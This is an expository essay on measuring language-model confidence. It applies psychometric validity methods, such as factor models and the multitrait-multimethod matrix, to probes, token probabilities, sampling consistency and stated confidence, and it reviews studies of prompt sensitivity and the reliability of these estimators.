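Psychologists could not observe anxiety or intelligence directly, and the tests they wrote for each agreed only in part, so they developed methods for finding out whether such tests share a construct. These methods also work for confidence estimators. Just as a psychologist compares two tests across many people, a researcher can compare two estimators across many questions put to one model. Both comparisons use the correlation r, which is 1 when two scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

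### What makes a measure valid

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other things. They called these laws a nomological network. At least some of the laws must involve something observable, or nobody could test a claim about the construct.

In their invented example, a researcher proposes test X as a measure of proneness to anxiety. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks reduce mental efficiency, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or career goals. Academic ambition should correlate with both, so these results also support the researcher against a sceptic who says X measures ambition.

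A network for confidence would include similar predictions. A model's confidence in an answer should rise when the prompt contains good evidence for that answer, and it should not depend on how many ways the answer can be phrased. Sequence probability does depend on phrasing, which counts against it as a measure of confidence in an answer's meaning.

Two procedures can measure the same thing without resembling each other. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory in entirely different ways, but they call both temperature because their theory relates both readings to one variable. A measure can also become more trusted than the standard first used to check it. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch, and they now trust the thermometer over touch. Correctness is likewise a sensible first standard for measures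 of confidence, but a model can be sure and wrong, so an estimator that predicted every error would not be a perfect measure of how sure the model was.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn that when two tests correlate less than expected, either test could be poor or the construct could be badly conceived, and the correlation alone does not show which. The same three explanations are possible if a probe and a sampling share correlate weakly.

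Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a stricter standard. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, so correlation is not enough. Suppose a model is less sure about chemistry than about history, and a probe only detects a question's subject. The probe's scores would correlate with the model's credences. But if the model became surer about one chemistry question, the probe's score would not change, so the probe would not meet the causal condition. *Rethinking Psychological Measurement Validity* keeps this condition and adds that the effect must be strong enough. This addition is useful for neural networks, where one internal quantity may slightly affect very many others.

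Under the causal standard, experiments are a better test than correlations. A researcher could add a trustworthy document to the prompt, which should raise the model's credence in the right answer, and check whether every estimator's output rises. Correlations are easier to collect and can rule out some structures before anyone runs such an experiment.

### The factor model

A factor model writes the idea of a shared construct as an equation. For one estimator and question q,

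score(q) = λ · trait(q) + μ · method(q) + error(q)

The trait is the attribute the estimator is supposed to measure, here confidence. The method term stands for anything else that raises or lowers all the scores a researcher obtains with the same method, such as a model's tendency to reply "True" to certain kinds of question, whatever the researcher asks about them. The numbers λ and μ are called loadings. If the three terms are independent, and the score, trait and method each have a variance of 1, then λ² is the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait, μ² is the share from the method, and the rest is random error.

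Reliability, the share of variance that repeats when someone measures again, equals λ² + μ² in this model, because the method's influence repeats as well. A score can therefore be very reliable but barely reflect the trait. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave models a questionnaire about their own habits, such as hedging and refusing requests. All five scales had an internal reliability of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behavior was only 0.09.

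Random error lowers the correlation between two scores, and the standard correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, divides by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

corrected r₁₂ = r₁₂ / √(reliability₁ · reliability₂)

The random error in sampling consistency is easy to calculate. If the true shares for a set of questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share estimated from K samples has a reliability of K / (K + 2), which is 0.83 for ten samples. If this share correlates 0.50 with a probe whose reliability is 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.50 / √(0.83 · 0.90) = 0.58. Noise therefore explains little of the disagreement in this example, and most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between the measures. In Contreras's data, the correction raised the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71, but the correlations for the other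 four scales stayed between −0.18 and 0.26.

The correction assumes that the two scores have independent random errors. If a researcher computes both from the same ten samples, an unrepresentative batch will shift them in the same direction, and the corrected figure will be too high.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a factor fitted to differences between people does not describe what happens inside any one person. By the same reasoning, a confidence factor fitted across questions could explain why a model scores higher on some questions than on others, but it would not show that the network computes a single quantity when it answers a particular question.

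### Why three estimators cannot test a one-factor model

The simplest hypothesis is that a single trait accounts for all the correlations, with no method terms. Under that hypothesis the correlation between any two estimators is the product of their loadings:

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃, r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃

These are three equations in three unknowns, and they have a solution for almost any positive correlations:

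λ₁² = r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃

with matching formulas for λ₂ and λ₃. If the correlations are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the loadings are 0.87, 0.69 and 0.58. Multiplying them in pairs gives back 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 exactly. The fit is perfect, and it had to be, so it is no evidence for the hypothesis.

A one-factor model can fit perfectly even when the hypothesis that all the scores share one construct is false. For example, three scores could be a + b, a + c and b + c, where a, b and c are independent components with equal variances. Each pair of scores shares one component, so each correlation is 0.50. The one-factor model fits with three loadings of 0.71, although no component enters all three scores.

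Three correlations can contradict a single-factor model only when they require an impossible loading. On the responsiveness scale, Contreras found a correlation of 0.53 between language models' self-reports and ratings by AI judges, 0.18 between self-reports and human ratings, and 0.59 between the AI and human ratings. A single factor would require a squared loading of 0.53 · 0.59 / 0.18 = 1.74 for the AI judges, but a squared loading cannot exceed 1. However, the study had only 25 language models, and Contreras concludes that sampling error could account for the excess.

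A fourth measure changes the position, because it brings the number of correlations to six while the number of loadings rises only to four. Two constraints are left over, and the data can break them:

r₁₂ · r₃₄ = r₁₃ · r₂₄ = r₁₄ · r₂₃

If the one-factor model is true, each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. Suppose a fourth estimator with a loading of 0.50 joins the three above. It should correlate 0.43, 0.35 and 0.29 with them, which makes all three products 0.17. If its correlation with the third estimator is 0.50 instead of 0.29, the first product rises to 0.30 while the other two stay at 0.17, and the one-factor model fails. The correlation would be higher like this if the third and fourth estimators shared a method, for instance if both were probes.

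Passing the test would not show that the shared factor is confidence. Four estimators could satisfy the equalities because they all vary with how obscure a question is. A researcher would have to measure something else as well to find out what the factor is.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and tabulating all the correlations. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, since both affect its scores. They ask four things of the table:

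- Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
- They should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods are used.

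Meeting the first requirement is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests rarely met all four. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test for the same traits. The peer ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, while the peer rating and test score for the same trait correlated between 0.10 and 0.16. The peer ratings probably reflected how much the children liked one another, but on their own they could have led someone to conclude that the four traits go together.

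Tests can also fail by correlating too strongly with measures of something else. Three subtests of "social intelligence" from the 1930s had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of mental alertness that used different tasks. The data therefore gave no reason to regard social intelligence as a separate ability. A set of confidence estimators would fail in the same way if they correlated as strongly with a question's general difficulty as with one another.

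The methods should be as independent as possible, and Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between two methods shows reliability if they are very similar and validity if they are very different. Comparing two batches of ten samples from one model mostly tests reliability, while comparing a sampling share with a hidden-state probe comes closer to testing validity.

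In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) applied the matrix to personality traits. They gave 18 language models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They repeated the items under 1,250 variations of the prompt and treated each variation as a separate test-taker. Each variation included one of 50 short self-descriptions for the model to match. In the two best models, scores for the same trait correlated 0.90 on average across the questionnaires, about 0.5 higher than the correlations between different traits. In base models, which had no training in following instructions, the same-trait correlations were close to zero.

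The figure of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers scored both questionnaires the same way, by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the response options. The two "methods" differ only in their items, so any tendency in how a model distributes probability over a five-point scale would affect both.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the matrix to ratings of machine-written summaries. Three experts scored 1,700 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with each expert treated as a method. Rank correlations between different experts' coherence ratings were 0.69 to 0.81. A single expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated nearly as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71, so the experts may have been rating the same quality both times. An automatic coherence score from GPT-4 did worse, correlating 0.65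 with the experts' ratings of coherence but 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and of relevance.

### Designing the matrix for confidence

In a matrix for confidence, the unit is the question, the model stays the same, and the methods are the three internal estimators. The second trait must be something all three methods can measure. One candidate is the question's clarity, or how close it is to having a single reading. For example, "In which year did the Second World War end in Europe?" is much clearer than "When did the war end?"

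| Method | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | A probe trained to predict whether the model's answer is right | A probe trained to predict whether human readers agreed on one reading |
| Token probability | The probability of "True" when the evaluator asks whether the answer is right | The probability of "True" when the evaluator asks whether the question has only one reading |
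| Sampling consistency | The share of ten answers that agree in meaning with the model's most likely answer | The share of ten restatements of the question that agree in meaning with the most likely restatement |

Within each row, the two measures should differ only in what they are about, so both probes should read the same layer at the same position, and both prompts should use the same layout. All the confidence scores should apply to the same answer, such as the model's most likely one, because question-level and answer-level scores have different targets. The evaluator should train the probes on one set of questions and compute the correlations on another. Scores from different estimators may rise with credence along different curves, so it is safer to correlate ranks than raw scores.

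The table below shows invented results for such an experiment. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Confidence, probe | Clarity, probe | Confidence, token | Clarity, token | Confidence, sampling | Clarity, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, probe | (0.88) | | | | | |
| Clarity, probe | 0.66 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Confidence, token | 0.51 | 0.30 | (0.88) | | | |
| Clarity, token | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.67 | (0.86) | | |
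| Confidence, sampling | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.31 | (0.82) | |
| Clarity, sampling | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.62 | (0.81) |

The three correlations between confidence scores are 0.51, 0.47 and 0.53. An evaluator with only these correlations would fit one factor, find loadings of 0.67, 0.76 and 0.70, and might report that the estimators measure one thing.

The whole table supports a more qualified conclusion. Scores for the same trait from different methods correlate at about 0.50, so the methods converge. Different traits measured by different methods correlate at only about 0.30, so the confidence scores share something specific to confidence. But different traits measured by the same method correlate at about 0.65. A probe's confidence score correlates more strongly with a probe's clarity score than with any other estimator's confidence score. The estimators overlap but are not interchangeable.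 The requirement about patterns can't be checked here, because it takes at least three traits, and two traits have only one correlation with each other.

The factor model shows how much each source contributes. If all six measures have equal loadings and the methods are unrelated, the averages give

same trait, different methods: λ² = 0.50

different traits, different methods: λ² · φ = 0.30, so φ = 0.60

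different traits, same method: λ² · φ + μ² = 0.65, so μ² = 0.35

where φ is the correlation between confidence and clarity themselves. Half of a typical score's variance comes from its trait, 35% from its method and 15% from random error. The trait still contributes more than the method, even though the same-method correlations are the highest in the table. They are that high partly because the two traits are related. If confidence and clarity had been unrelated, the same-method correlations would have been 0.35, and the estimators would have passed.

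The choice of second trait can therefore determine the result, and Campbell and Fiske advise including traits that should be independent of each other. Clarity and confidence are not independent if the model's answers also vary more when a question is ambiguous. An evaluator can weaken this link by measuring clarity on the original question and confidence on a version that spells out the intended reading. The evaluator can also weaken it by choosing questions so that obscure facts are equally common among clear and ambiguous ones.

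The split into 50%, 35% and 15% derives three unknowns from three averages, so it fits whatever the averages are. The three-estimator case has the same weakness. A less restrictive model would let each measure have its own loadings and let the methods correlate, but it would have 16 unknowns (six trait loadings, six method loadings, one correlation between traits and three between methods), and the table has only 15 correlations. Adding a third trait would give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns.

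Even with enough data, fitting this less restrictive model often fails to converge or yields negative variances. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report these failures even on data simulated from the model itself. Simpler versions are more stable, but they restrict the effects that methods can have, and experts disagree about which version to use. Marsh and colleagues recommend measuring each combination of trait and method in several ways, estimating the correlations with random error removed, and then testing Campbell and Fiske's comparisons with standard errors. For a language model, that could mean using three wordings of the "True" or "False" prompt, three batches of samples, and three probes trained on different questions.

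### Four structures that could lie behind the scores

| Structure | Correlations it predicts | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Correlations are products of loadings, and the equalities for four measures hold. Sharing a method adds nothing. | Changing the model's credence moves every estimator. |
| One factor plus method factors | All confidence scores correlate, and scores from the same method correlate more than the traits alone would explain. | Changing the credence moves every estimator. Changing a method's settings moves all its scores, whatever they are about. |
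| Several correlated constructs | Confidence scores fall into clusters that remain after correction for unreliability, without a matching rise in same-method correlations across traits. | Some changes move one cluster and leave the others alone. |
| An index with no common cause | Any correlations are possible, including zero. | Each component can move separately, and the index moves only because the evaluator included that component. |

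A one-factor structure would support the common practice of using whichever estimator is convenient, as long as researchers allow for its loading and noise. If there are also method factors, a single estimator is a poor stand-in for confidence, and an average of several works better. With the invented figures, the trait accounts for 50% of the variance of one estimator and 75% of the variance of the average of three, because the method terms and errors partly cancel.

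Averaging the estimators would make little sense if they measured several constructs. The spread of a model's answers and its readiness to endorse an answer it has just seen might be separate but correlated attributes, like height and weight. Their average would describe neither one well on questions where the two disagree, and those questions matter most for judging honesty.

Correlations among three confidence scores cannot distinguish method factors from separate constructs, because either one lowers the agreement between estimators. Scores for the second trait, clarity, help tell them apart. If sampling itself distorts the scores, for example because a low temperature makes all outputs more uniform, the distortion should affect restatements of a question as well as answers. If sampling consistency instead measures a separate attribute of answers, the clarity scores should not share it.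 Whether something counts as a method factor or a construct also depends partly on the researcher's purpose. Campbell and Fiske note that one tester's unwanted response habit can be the trait another tester wants to study. Similarly, a researcher interested in how sharply post-training concentrates a model's outputs would treat that concentration as the subject rather than a distortion.

Socioeconomic status is the usual example of an index with no common cause. Researchers compute it from income, education and occupation without supposing that it causes them. An evaluator could likewise average the sequence probability, sampling share and probe reading for Canberra (0.35, 0.60 and 0.80) and report 0.58. This average might predict errors well, but dropping a component would change its definition. Because it has no meaning apart from its formula, it could not be the "real" confidence that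 a model misreports.

*Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* argues that common-cause models and index models both tend to misdescribe the things that have effects in the world, because those things usually have many dimensions. It also argues that factor analysis cannot adequately test either kind of model. If that is right, a good fit to any row of the table above is provisional until experiments on the language model support it.

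### What can distort the result

The most direct way to create artificial agreement between two measures is to train one on the other's output, as Ghosh and colleagues did when they trained a probe on disagreement among samples. Campbell and Fiske met a similar problem in an assessment study in which staff, teammates and the subjects themselves rated the same traits. Staff and teammates agreed best, but the staff had access to the teammates' ratings when making their own. Training a probe on whether the model's answers are correct avoids this dependence on another estimator.

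Pooling datasets can create a correlation between estimators that are unrelated within each dataset. Suppose two estimators both average 0.80 on an easy dataset and 0.40 on a hard one, with a standard deviation of 0.20 and no correlation within either dataset. If the datasets are the same size, the correlation over all the questions is 0.50, and it comes entirely from the difference between the datasets. Computing correlations within each dataset removes this effect, but questions within a dataset also vary in difficulty, which can produce a correlation in the same way. Comparing several answers to the same question is more thorough because it holds difficulty constant, but it works only for estimators that can score individual answers.

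Difficulty could also serve as a third trait in the matrix. The evaluator could train a probe to predict how often other models get a question right. The evaluator could also ask the model whether most people would know the answer, then measure the probability of "True" or the share of repeated samples that say most people would. If the confidence scores correlated as highly with these difficulty measures as with one another, the supposed confidence factor would probably be general difficulty.

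Ceiling effects, by contrast, hide agreement. If nearly every question is easy, the scores cluster near the top, leaving little variation for the measures to share. If two estimators correlate 0.70 over a varied set of questions, and an evaluator selects an easier set on which one of them has half the standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.44 under the usual assumptions of a linear relation and constant scatter, although neither estimator has changed. A ceiling that affects only some measures is more misleading, because their low correlations then look like a failure to measure the trait. In the assessment study, people rated themselves so favourably that their self-ratings covered a narrow range, which partly explains why those ratings agreed less well with everyone else's. A version of P(True) that is near certainty on almost every question, as in CoherenceBench, has the same problem.

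Some estimators also agree because they are computed from the same numbers. At temperature 1, the sampling share estimates the total probability of all the strings that express an answer, so a correlation close to 1 between the two would confirm the arithmetic and the grouping of answers but provide no evidence about credence. The full version of semantic entropy also uses those probabilities. P(True) is more independent because it comes from a second prompt. Hidden-state probes are not fully separate, since the network computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state and a probe there can partly reconstruct the token probabilities. Placing the probe at an earlier layer reduces that overlap, although the model's later computations still depend on the earlier layers.

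## Does each estimator give stable readings?

Random error can make two estimators correlate weakly even if they measure the same thing. Researchers can correct the correlation for unreliability, but only if they know how reliable each estimator is.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is consistency across repeats of the same prompt with the same settings, from parallel-forms reliability, which is consistency across differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Test-retest checks are still necessary at temperature 0, because rounding differs between runs and providers update models without notice. An estimator's readings can be almost identical each time one prompt is repeated and still change a great deal when the prompt is reworded.

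### Chance variation in agreement scores

Simple arithmetic gives the random error in sampling consistency. If a model gives an answer with true probability g, the share of K independent samples that contain it has a standard error of

SE = √(g(1 − g) / K)

For a true rate of 0.7 and ten samples, the standard error is √(0.21 / 10) = 0.14. About 30% of the time, ten samples would give a share of 0.5 or less, or of 0.9 or more. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 samples. With only three samples, it is 0.26, and the share can take only four values. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used three extra samples per question. The coarseness of its agreement score may partly explain why that score predicted errors less well than stated confidence did.

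Discrete semantic entropy also tends to be too low when it is computed from few samples. Ten samples will miss a meaning with a probability of 0.1 about 35% of the time, and the formula then assigns that meaning zero probability. Ten samples also can't give an entropy above ln 10 = 2.30 nats, although twenty equally likely meanings have an entropy of 3.00 nats. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the discrete version, at the usual sample size of ten, was lower on average than a reference computed from 100 samples and their token probabilities.

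The error also depends on the questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean squared error was 0.68 on HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer, and 1.68 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each. McCabe and colleagues reduced these errors to 0.45 and 0.80 with a correction based on methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Without a correction, semantic entropy can understate uncertainty most on questions with the most possible answers, which can change how it ranks questions.

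### The same answer after different prompts

Token probability has almost no random error, since a model assigns the same probabilities each time it processes the same text, apart from rounding. However, the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, using 734 to 1,155 questions for each of the 20 model-dataset pairs.

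In every setting, a prompt asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang kept that answer, its stated probability and its label as right or wrong fixed. They then computed the answer's length-normalised probability in three contexts:

- **Bare question.** The user's turn contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's turn starts with the answer.
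- **Label in the reply.** The user's turn contains only the question, and "Answer:" moves to the start of the model's turn.
- **Original prompt.** The user's turn contains the full request for a guess and a probability, and the model's turn starts with "Guess:". This is the context in which the model produced the answer.

| Average over 20 settings | Bare question | Label in the reply | Original prompt |
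|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.185 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of the token score | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than the token score when the context is a bare question, but worse when it is the original prompt. The average size of the AUROC gap between them was 0.145 after the bare question, and changing the context moved it by 0.189. In 8 of the 20 settings, the better score changed and the 95% intervals supported a winner in both contexts. Calibration error showed a similar pattern, with an initial gap of 0.304, a shift of 0.287 and again 8 reversals. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same effect, but it was weaker in base models, where the original prompt improved the AUROC in only 9 of 20 settings.

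To find the cause, Kim and Kang added the parts of the original prompt one at a time. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, the token score's AUROC was 0.549 for the question alone and 0.722 with an added instruction to give only a short guess. Adding the rest of the output format raised it to 0.742, and adding the request for a probability lowered it to 0.709. With "Guess:" instead, the probability request changed the AUROC by only 0.002. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking for a short answer.

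A likely reason is that this instruction leaves the model fewer ways to phrase its reply, so phrasing affects the score less. The instruction also raised the mean token score from 0.185 to 0.562, as expected if the model has fewer phrasings to choose from.

Scoring after the original prompt also favours the answer that the model produced from that prompt. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question using only the short-guess instruction. The two answers scored nearly the same after the bare question, but after the original prompt, the answer from that prompt scored 0.187 higher. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the models had picked the most likely token at each step in that context. A threshold chosen for a model's own answers will therefore be too strict for answers from other sources.

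### Confidence in supplied answers

Kim and Kang also tested whether stated confidence depends on the content of an answer or on its wording. They placed an answer they chose after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. When they supplied the model's own answer, its mean confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any setting, so the procedure itself had little effect.

TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. Models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's main form than for the first alternative listed. The difference disappeared when the two forms were identical. The main form matched the model's own correct answer 77% of the time and the alternative 18%, so models may be more confident in wording they would have generated.

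Correctness had a smaller effect. Across all four datasets, models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave the reference answer less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. When a model had got a question wrong, it was about as confident in its own answer as in the correct one.

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token probability. The last column lists findings behind each item.

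| Choice | What to report | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | The original prompt favoured the answer it had produced by 0.187 |
| Scored answer | That the token score and the correctness label both use the model's answer | Scoring the reference answer instead lowered the mean score from 0.732 to 0.273 after the original prompt |
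| Scoring context | The full prompt, chat template and starting position of the answer | The AUROC gap moved by 0.189 |
| Token aggregation | The formula that combines token probabilities | The AUROC gap moved by 0.026 to 0.070 |
| Correctness rule | The grading rule and answer format | Exact matching moved the calibration gap by 0.181 after the bare question and 0.005 after the original prompt |
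| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE | The context with the better ECE depended on the model's accuracy |
| ECE estimator | The estimator and its bins | The calibration gap moved by 0.027 or less |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the gap between the two scores | Five of 13 apparent AUROC reversals lacked statistical support |
| Supplied answer | Its source and exact text | A different correct form changed stated confidence by 0.114 |

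Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 published comparisons and found that only 11 fully specified the context of the probability-based score. Six of those used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used one that did. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about whether stated confidence or token probability works better.

### Stable scores that ignore the answer

A good estimator should respond to changes in meaning and ignore changes in wording. Xia and colleagues tested ten estimators on 11 models and four datasets, using three measures:

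- **Robustness** is one minus the average standard deviation of the scores when the instruction is reworded and the answer keeps its meaning.
- **Stability** is one minus the average standard deviation among sampled answers with the same meaning.
- **Sensitivity** is how much more the scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

The first measure used ten wordings of the instruction, and the other two used ten sampled answers. The table shows some of the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, averaged over the models.

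| Estimator | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| P(IK), a probe at the end of the question | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

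P(IK) is perfectly stable only because it is computed from the question alone. Stated confidence is almost as stable and nearly as insensitive to the answer. The probe applied at the end of the answer is the most sensitive but the least robust.

These measures depend on how widely an estimator spreads its scores. Platt scaling, which passes scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, made sequence likelihood look more robust and less sensitive because it squeezed the scores together. AUROC didn't change because the curve preserves the order of the answers. Reliability avoids this problem by comparing the unwanted variation with the total variation. Suppose rewording a prompt moves a score with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives a robustness of 0.95. If the scores have an overall standard deviation of 0.25, their reliability is 1 − 0.05² / 0.25² = 0.96. If the overall standard deviation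 is only 0.06, because nearly every score is close to 1, their reliability is 0.31. Xia and colleagues' high robustness scores therefore don't establish high reliability, especially for stated confidence.

All ten of Xia and colleagues' prompts told the model to give only the answer, so they did not vary the instruction that mattered most in Kim and Kang's experiment. This may explain why Xia and colleagues found a robustness of 0.94 for sequence likelihood while Kim and Kang found large shifts. Xia and colleagues left out sampling consistency because their measures already compare repeated answers.

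### Probes and paraphrases

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, found that an estimator can perform steadily on a benchmark while its individual scores change. They compared five kinds of estimator on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. The estimators had to separate true statements from false ones in one task and predict whether the model would answer a question correctly in the other. Trained probes did best in both tasks.

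Mahaut and colleagues then paraphrased each input about eight times. The estimators' overall performance barely changed, but the probe's score for some individual statements varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Increases for some statements can offset decreases for others, so a stable average over a benchmark is poor evidence that the reading for one answer is stable. An evaluator needs that reading to be stable before accusing a model of misreporting its confidence in the answer.

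One explanation is that the probes had learned the wording of their training examples. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by adding typos to statements, changing their word order, negating them and translating them into French and Spanish, then training new probes on the altered text. The new probes still got worse at separating true from false statements as the text became less like ordinary English prose. On a set of simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) declined faster than the probes. Performance also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

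Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself depends on familiar wording. But typos and machine translation also make a statement harder to understand, so a model with stable knowledge could reasonably become less sure of what the statement means. Milder changes have less effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) added phrases such as "To be precise" before answers, and a probe on Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.926 on new questions, compared with 0.998 on the original answers it was trained on. This difference combines the effects of new wording and new questions.

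### Validity screens for stated confidence

Small changes to the request usually change stated confidence only modestly. *Look It Up* (2025) found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the scores from two nearly identical wordings in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Meyer and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash about the same 99 trivia answers in different ways, including asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Overconfidence can also persist across wordings. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small open models stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, averaged over prompt variants. Changing the format can matter much more. Ghosh and colleagues found that three formats gave almost unrelated scores.

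Even a perfectly repeatable score is useless if the model gives the same reply to every question. Clinical questionnaires have a similar problem with people who answer "true" to every item, so the MMPI-3, a widely used personality test, includes validity scales that clinicians check before they interpret anything else. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, April 2026) adapted these scales to language models. Twenty models answered 524 items and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Cacioli classed the confidence data from four of the models as invalid.

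Cacioli replaced those results in November. The software had recorded 71 questions that DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer as confident replies, and the scoring had counted them as errors. The corrected screen in Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, first removes declined questions and any values that the software filled in. It then looks for three patterns:

- Blanket confidence, where the model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers.
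- Blanket withdrawal, where the model withdraws at least half of its correct answers.
- Inversion, where the model withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones.

A model passes only if it shows none of these patterns and its decisions measurably track correctness. On the 452 items with reliable scoring, 15 models passed, four were indeterminate and one failed. The model that failed, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers but was indeterminate because a verdict of blanket confidence requires at least 35 wrong answers.

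The verdicts are unstable. When Cacioli repeatedly drew random halves of the items, only six of the 20 models received the same verdict at least 90% of the time. A model can also pass with an AUROC barely above chance. Gemma 3 12B passed with an AUROC of 0.505 when confidence was on a scale from 0 to 100 and the cut-off was 95.

### Noise or separate quantities?

Instability could mean that each protocol gives a noisy reading of one real quantity, or that each protocol defines a quantity of its own. To tell these apart, suppose a researcher scores question q under protocol p on repetition r:

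score = question(q) + protocol(p) + interaction(q, p) + error(q, p, r)

The protocol term raises or lowers every score equally, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. The error term changes with each repetition and averages out. The interaction varies between questions but not between repetitions, so two protocols can rank the questions differently no matter how many times each is repeated. If instability is only noise, the interaction should be small.

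When the settings are fixed, much of the instability in sampling consistency is noise, which more samples will reduce. Changing the temperature or the prompt changes the probability that the samples estimate, so more samples won't remove the resulting variation.

Noise can't explain Kim and Kang's results for token probability. The scores have almost no random error, and a change that preserves the order of the answers cannot affect the AUROC, so the rise from 0.568 to 0.757 must come from an interaction. The AUROC rose in all 20 settings, whereas noise would have raised it in some and lowered it in others. Kim and Kang also fitted a curve in one context to convert token scores into calibrated probabilities, then applied it in the other. In every setting, the Brier score was worse than with a curve fitted in the context where it was applied, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average depending on the method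 and direction.

An interaction could appear even if the contexts measure the same kind of confidence. The score after a bare question could reflect the same credence as the score after the original prompt, mixed with irrelevant variation in phrasing. If so, the contexts should agree better when both prompts ask for a short answer. Kim and Kang's results fit this prediction. The AUROC gap changed by only 0.050 between the short-guess instruction and the original prompt, with no well-supported reversals. This evidence is indirect because two scores can have equal AUROCs and still rank individual answers differently.

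The case for separate quantities is stronger for stated confidence. Among 20 models that gave confidence from 0 to 100, Cacioli found a correlation of 0.88 between their AUROCs on two samples of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. But the models' performance in this format had almost no relation to how well their decisions to keep or withdraw answers tracked correctness in an earlier test (rank correlation −0.07). DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had AUROCs of about 0.77 in the numerical format, although one had failed the earlier test and the other's decisions there were unrelated to correctness. Separate quantities would produce results like these, which repeat within a format but not across formats. However, the two tests also used different questions, and many models made few errors on the earlier one, so the format may not be the only cause.

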